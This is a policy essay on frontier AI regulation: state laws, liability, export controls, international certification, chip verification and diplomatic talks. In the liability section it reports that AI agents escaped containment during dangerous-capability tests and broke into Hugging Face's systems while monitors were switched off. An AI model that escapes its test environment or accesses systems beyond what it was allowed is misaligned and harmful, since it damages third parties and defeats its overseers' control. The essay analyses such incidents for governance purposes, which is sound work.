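New York's RAISE Act divides enforcement between two bodies. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster. A new office in the Department of Financial Services monitors compliance. It can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of who owns it and whom to contact, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

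The office can also write rules to carry out the Act, a broad power that no California agency has under SB 53. This power may matter more than the fines, because the office could specify what a vague duty requires without waiting for the legislature. The department also has nearly a decade of experience enforcing cybersecurity rules.

Both laws could face a federal challenge. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his later policy framework calls for overriding state laws on AI development. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court or Congress to block either one. Duball reports that Congress has tried to override state AI rules before. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would have no binding safety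 duties of this kind in the United States.

### Who is at fault when an agent acts

Liability lets victims act when no regulator does, and the compensation goes to them. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. They brought it under California's computer crime law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

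California's computer crime law mostly concerns people who knowingly enter a system without permission. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the law doesn't treat an agent as a person who can know things. The plaintiffs can point to the team that noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI could answer that knowing about unauthorised internet access doesn't mean knowing that a break-in would follow.

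Another Californian law, AB 316, has applied since January 2026 and bars a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The developer is not automatically liable, however, and can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it.

Negligence may suit such cases better, because it depends on whether the company took reasonable care rather than on what it knew about the attack. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. To take invented figures, if monitoring every hacking test cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 million break-in from 10% to 2%, it would prevent $8 million of expected harm a year, and omitting it would be negligent under Hand's rule. OpenAI already had monitors but left them off, so it would be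 hard for the company to argue that monitoring was impractical.

A minimum standard would make negligence easier to prove, since a court could compare the developer's conduct with a written requirement. Without one, each side hires experts to say what a careful developer would have done. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply.

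Lawmakers could go further and make developers pay for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took every reasonable precaution. Under this rule, called strict liability, victims would not need to obtain internal logs to prove fault, and the cost would fall on the only party able to improve containment. But the agents escaped during tests of dangerous abilities, and developers might run fewer such tests if they had to pay for every accident. Requiring the tests by law would reduce that risk.

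### Federal control without a licensing law

The US government has taken models off the market without a law on AI safety. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both cases. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from certain foreign users. The government can use them to stop a model quickly, but they don't define how safe the model must be before it can return.

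Also in June, a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government a model up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing system. In August, leading developers agreed to the framework, which has not been published. Nolan reports that officials from several agencies run the review and that the model stays in a high-security environment, where the developer's staff may have only limited access to it. If so, the review also restricts internal use for up to a month, which few other rules do.

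Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls this a "de facto licensing regime". The description is largely fair for the few companies concerned. The framework doesn't formally require permission before release, as a licence would, but a developer that has seen Anthropic lose its two best models for 19 days has good reason to treat a request as an order. Companies also lack protections that a licensing law would usually provide, such as published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal.

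The Federal Trade Commission used its more established powers on 14 October to demand documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. The agency could act against false claims about safety without deciding how safe a model should be.

### Approval first or action afterwards

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws and let outside evaluators work without a licence. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws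 was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The events of June are the best argument for involving a court. A hearing would force officials to produce evidence and would make it harder for them to punish a company for political reasons. Anthropic had already clashed with the Department of War over military uses of its models. The company would also benefit commercially from a rule that makes its releases hard to stop, but that doesn't refute the concern about arbitrary power.

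Amodei has publicly proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. The leaked bill would grant this power, but officials could seldom use it, mainly because of the word "imminent". A model might help someone make a biological weapon two years after its release, and the tests for that danger are often ambiguous. On such evidence the government would probably lose its case, even if the expected harm were enormous. It would also have to prove that case about a system the developer understands far better than it does.

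US merger law offers a middle course. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days. To block the merger, officials must go to court, but they only have to show that its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". A similar law for AI could require developers to submit test results and wait. The government would need a court's approval to extend the delay, but it would only have to show a serious risk that the developer had not ruled out.

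In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared rules made in advance with lawsuits brought after harm occurs. Lawsuits work better when companies know more about the danger than regulators do, and they cost the state little unless harm occurs. Advance rules work better when the harm could exceed what a company can pay, or when victims may never find out who caused it. Frontier AI developers know their models best, but a pandemic started with the help of AI could cost more than any developer is worth, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used.

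The choice between lawsuits and prior approval therefore depends on the harm. Lawsuits can deal with a faulty chatbot that loses customers' money. Prior approval makes more sense for the few models that could contribute to mass death. It would still delay some harmless releases, and officials who lack good tests could approve a dangerous model.

China already requires a form of approval for many public chatbots. Besides passing the security assessment, a company must apply to register the service with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which forwards the application for national review. The government calls this "filing", but a company can't legally launch such a service without it. Regulators can order a provider to correct a fault and suspend the service if the provider refuses. Apps built on a model that has already completed this process go through a simpler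 local procedure.

The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. An approval system can thus handle many products, at least when officials mainly check whether answers are acceptable. Testing whether a model could help make a weapon takes much longer. The Chinese rules don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. They wouldn't cover agents that escaped from an internal test, although China's general laws against hacking would still apply.

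## Enforcement across borders

Like China's filing rules, other national rules have a limited reach. A developer can move its staff and weights to another country, people can use a model from almost anywhere, and victims may live in a country with no rules that reach the developer.

Suppose a company rents servers abroad, and an agent it runs there hacks into a bank in Barbados and steals money. A Barbadian court can award the bank damages. But if the company owns nothing in Barbados, the bank has to ask a court in the company's home country to enforce the judgment. The home country's regulator may have no AI law to apply, and authorities in the country where the servers are located may learn about the agent only after the theft.

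### Market access as a lever

A government can make compliance a condition of selling to its people, wherever the seller is based. The EU's AI Act works this way, so a developer that moved from Paris to a country without AI rules would still have to comply to keep its European customers. This works better for governments with large markets. The EU has about 450 million people, and few companies would give up that market to avoid a month of tests. A developer that disliked Barbados's rules could stop serving the country and lose few customers.

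Small countries gain leverage by acting together. A hypothetical developer makes $2 billion a year in profit and would save $300 million a year by moving somewhere without rules. If a group of countries bans developers that leave, moving is profitable only when the group accounts for less than 15% of the developer's profit. If half the customers in those countries evade the ban, for instance by hiding their location, the threshold rises to 30%. A group of large, rich countries could plausibly account for that much even without the United States.

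The threat of exclusion from a market is much weaker for open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away loses no revenue when a country bans it, and copies stay available on other websites. A ban would stop law-abiding users such as banks and hospitals from using the model, but it would hardly affect criminals. Many developers of open models also sell hosted services, as Moonshot does, so the threat of exclusion may still influence what they publish.

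Countries also cannot use market access to enforce standards on a laboratory that sells nothing abroad, such as one that a government funds for its own use. The laboratory's AI agents could still escape from a test and attack computers in other countries.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed plan for using trade to enforce a minimum standard comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They call it jurisdictional certification, because an international body would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators. It would work in five steps:

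1. A group of countries agrees on minimum standards and founds an International AI Organization.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. It might require a licence for any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the companies that train such models, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation audits each country, checking both that the law matches the standards and that the regulator is able to enforce it.
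4. Certified countries refuse to import AI products from uncertified ones, including goods that such AI helped to make. They can also stop exporting advanced chips to them.
5. A country that doesn't apply these trade restrictions can lose its own certificate.

The last step is optional, but it solves a common problem with sanctions. Each country would like the others to punish an offender while it keeps trading. Under this rule, a country that kept trading would risk losing its own access to the other markets. Trager and colleagues warn that the rule could also make the scheme fragile, since if one large market left, others might follow.

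A developer in a certified country might move to an uncertified one to avoid the tests. It could transfer its model weights in under an hour, although the first country could treat the transfer as an illegal export and prosecute anyone who stayed behind. After moving, the developer couldn't import new chips or rent them in a certified country, because data centres there would lose their licences. It would have to use whatever chips its new host already owned, which would fall further behind with each new generation. Cloud platforms and app stores in certified countries would also have to drop its products.

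The ban on products would be easier to evade than the ban on chips. Some customers would reach the model through hidden connections. A software company in the uncertified country could use it to write programs and sell them abroad, and customs officers could not tell which model had written them. The developer could also publish the model's weights. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt. Their plan also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could exempt a favoured project by calling it military.

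### What aviation, banking and the ozone layer suggest

Trager and colleagues modelled their plan partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits countries' oversight of their airlines, and national regulators act on similar assessments. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the same standards. After a 2016 audit found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved the main safety concern. However, an AI model, unlike an aircraft, doesn't have to arrive at a place where someone can inspect it.

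The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" and a "black list" of countries with weak controls. Banks become wary of listed countries. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The task force also judges whether a country's rules achieve eleven specified results, since a government can pass a good law and ignore it. An international AI organisation would also need to check whether rules work in practice.

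The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required its members to stop trading those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, partly because of this rule and partly because poorer countries received aid and affordable substitutes became available. Members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty, because the finished product often carries no trace of the model.

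The ozone treaty also had an unusual advantage in catching cheats, because secret factories release gas into air that other countries can sample. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret AI training run, by contrast, may leave no trace outside the building except its use of electricity.

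Trade measures still seem to be one of the better enforcement tools. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of international treaties, which found that most had failed to achieve their intended effects and that those with trade or financial enforcement did best.

### An agency, a club or a halt

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would grow out of the network of government AI institutes, set safeguards, monitor compliance and later try out inspections of data centres. It would also help countries share the benefits of AI. A separate agreement would stop countries that ignored the safeguards from importing the most advanced chips. The plan closely resembles jurisdictional certification but gives international inspectors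 a larger role.

Trager and colleagues doubt that the nuclear model would transfer well to AI. Under the main nuclear treaty, the IAEA uses inspections to verify the declarations only of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would most need to inspect the United States and China, where the strongest developers are. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto and the process is slow and political.

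Willing countries could instead rely on mutual recognition, in which each accepts the others' tests or certificates. The EU and the United States already accept each other's inspections of many medicine factories, which spares companies a duplicate inspection. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that "middle powers", countries with some influence but no AI industry to match that of the United States or China, increasingly see the need to cooperate. They could start by accepting one another's tests or certificates, without waiting for either country to join.

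A developer could exploit such an arrangement by looking for the easiest tester. Suppose five countries recognise each other's certificates, and each has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model by mistake. If the mistakes are independent and the developer can apply to each in turn, the chance that at least one passes the model is about 41%. The agreement should therefore require developers to disclose earlier failures, and a failure in one country should count in all of them until the developer fixes the problem.

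The fourth design would stop the most advanced AI development. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think that artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using today's models.

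The proposed limit is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep getting more ability out of the same computing. They also argue that the ban must be worldwide. In late 2025 they estimated that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without global enforcement, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

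### What inspectors could check

| Design | What it must verify | Evidence | What works today | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | That a country enforces the standards | Laws, staffing, case files, visits to the regulator | Similar audits in aviation and banking | A regulator that is lenient with a favoured company |
| Agency with inspectors | That companies' declarations are true | Chip records and data-centre inspections | Counting chips at a known site | Undeclared sites; what the chips are computing |
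| Mutual recognition | That partners' tests are good enough | Shared tests and published test settings | Joint exercises on less sensitive tests | Secret weapons tests; changes to a model after testing |
| Halt | That nobody exceeds the limits or does banned research | All of the above, plus intelligence | Finding very large data centres | Small groups of chips; new training methods |

Chip records are the most promising starting point, because so few companies make advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could give every new chip an identity number, record each sale and send inspectors to check a random sample.

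Suppose a data centre has declared 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 500 randomly chosen chips has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has moved only 100, the chance is about 39%. Records of new chips don't show where existing ones are. Present records are so poor that the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, could only estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

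How much a few missing chips matter depends on the limit. This can be estimated roughly by assuming that each chip is an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip first sold in 2022, and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Approximate price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53 | 29,000 | $900 million |
| 10^24 operations, the limit in the proposed halt | 290 | $9 million |

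A site with 29,000 chips needs tens of megawatts and is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies, but a cluster of 290 needs only about as much power as some ordinary commercial buildings. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. To find larger clusters, the coalition would combine sales records, power data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. This search would be far more intrusive than anything a minimum standard for the largest developers needs.

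Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to establish what the chips are being used for. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the inspector learns nothing else about the work. But a chip that is busy serving customers might also respond late. Training is also getting harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a growing part of it consists of a model producing answers for another program to grade, which looks much like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant chips that can report how they are being used, but think inspectors would need continuous physical access until such chips exist.

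Shared tests could show whether a declared model meets the standard. To check that the company keeps using the tested version, inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would reveal a substitution on the servers they check, but not an undeclared second model. Many legitimate updates would also change the fingerprint and require a new check.

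Research is the hardest activity to verify, because training methods are as hard to track as they are to protect from theft, and small experiments may need only a few chips. Scher and colleagues would enforce their proposed research ban with legal prohibitions and several kinds of monitoring, but they acknowledge that new methods could make the whole agreement less effective.

### The Security Council meeting

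France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The company leaders who spoke asked for more international rules. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring models' abilities and assessing their risks. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a way for countries to verify each other's commitments and a system for announcing incidents that affect global security. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their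 agents do. Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down.

The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and safety. He also warned against forming a technology "clique" and forcing other countries to take sides, and urged countries to promote open-source models. Britain wanted a single set of global standards. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that France called for a global mechanism within the UN, while Russia said each state should decide on its own controls.

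The American position is incompatible with an international agency. The Chinese position supports shared governance in principle, but a certification scheme that Western countries founded and used to withhold chips would look much like the clique Fu described. China's enthusiasm for open models also conflicts with any rule that depends on controlling who has a model's weights. Either country could veto a binding scheme in the Security Council.

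### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than at the UN. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

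Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also said that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken the promise, and officials may not agree on what was promised.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. It doesn't require either country to accept inspectors or slow down, and both would want an early warning if an agent escaped and began attacking computers at random. Nuclear history offers an encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Five months later, countries on both sides of the Cold War adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Wilkinson,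 Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that a crisis could lead to global coordination, and they recommend preparing for one. Governments may draft an agreement hastily during a crisis, so it would help to have a tested text ready.

Trump's support for joint guardrails may be compatible with his rejection of global control. He seems to object mainly to international bodies with authority over American companies, and a bilateral deal would not create one. If so, a direct agreement in which each country checks the other is more likely than a new agency, though other countries would have no part in writing the agreement.

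### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies for 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can control AI and notice when it goes wrong, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

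The aim of independent checks could fairly easily become a testable rule, but "AI does what we want" can't be tested until someone defines who "we" are and how often a model may fail. UK AISI has promised to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency from the United States. Those details will show whether the plan contains rules that can be tested.

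Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). He deliberately used Trump's word "guardrails" so that everyone would be "talking the same language". Krasodomski (2026, *How the UK should push for safer AI*) argues that Britain can lead on safeguards against loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. Both are members of the G20, which makes it a more useful forum than a group of middle powers. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken its declarations, which aren't legally binding.

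Britain also has no AI law of its own, and will seek an international agreement before it introduces one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could spare companies from following two sets of rules. But under jurisdictional certification, a country without binding rules for developers could not be certified, however good its testing institute. A British law would give other governments something to recognise or copy, and would apply even if the G20 failed to agree.

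The Call for Control and Guterres's request for a common framework may also feed into the G20 talks.

### Sovereignty, secrecy, access and cheating

Governments object that an international scheme would let foreigners write their laws. Jurisdictional certification partly answers this, because national regulators would keep the power to license and punish companies, and countries could choose how to meet the standards. But a country that depends on imported chips could lose most of its AI industry if it refused certification, even though it might have had little influence over the standards. Nearly every country already accepts outside scrutiny of its aviation through ICAO's audits, partly because the great powers have similar interests in aviation, which isn't yet true of AI.

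Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues expect similar attempts to learn AI secrets. To keep international staff away from the most advanced companies, their plan leaves inspections to those companies' own governments. For sensitive standards, a few officials could see the evidence in private, or the organisation could accept a country's recommendation without the technical explanation. Trager and colleagues doubt that these measures would fully solve the problem. Trust is limited within countries too. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI in safety work.

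Poorer countries could fail an audit simply because they can't afford enough inspectors. Trager and colleagues would let the new organisation train local officials and monitor companies on behalf of any country that asked. That would help, but someone would have to pay for it, and the countries that own the most advanced chips could still use certification to protect their lead. A fair scheme would need a published list of reasons for refusing a certificate, a right of appeal and a promise that certified countries can buy chips. The plan does not guarantee that they can, since it treats certification as necessary but not sufficient for receiving exports.

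The risk that cheats will gain an advantage is much more serious under a halt than under a minimum standard. A developer that secretly skips a required month of tests gains about a month, and inspectors who need three months to discover this can still impose a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Under a halt, a secret project could overtake everyone who obeyed, and a penalty three months later might come too late. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would also give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence would be far worse. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller could reasonably reject the halt and still support common tests.

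It is harder to punish a powerful country for breaking the rules than to catch it. In 2025 the Financial Action Task Force's black list included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar but no large economy. If inspectors found that the United States or China had protected a developer that broke the rules, the other members would have to cut off one of their main suppliers of AI or chips, and few would do it. Smaller penalties would be more credible, such as refusing to certify that developer's next model or excluding it from government contracts.
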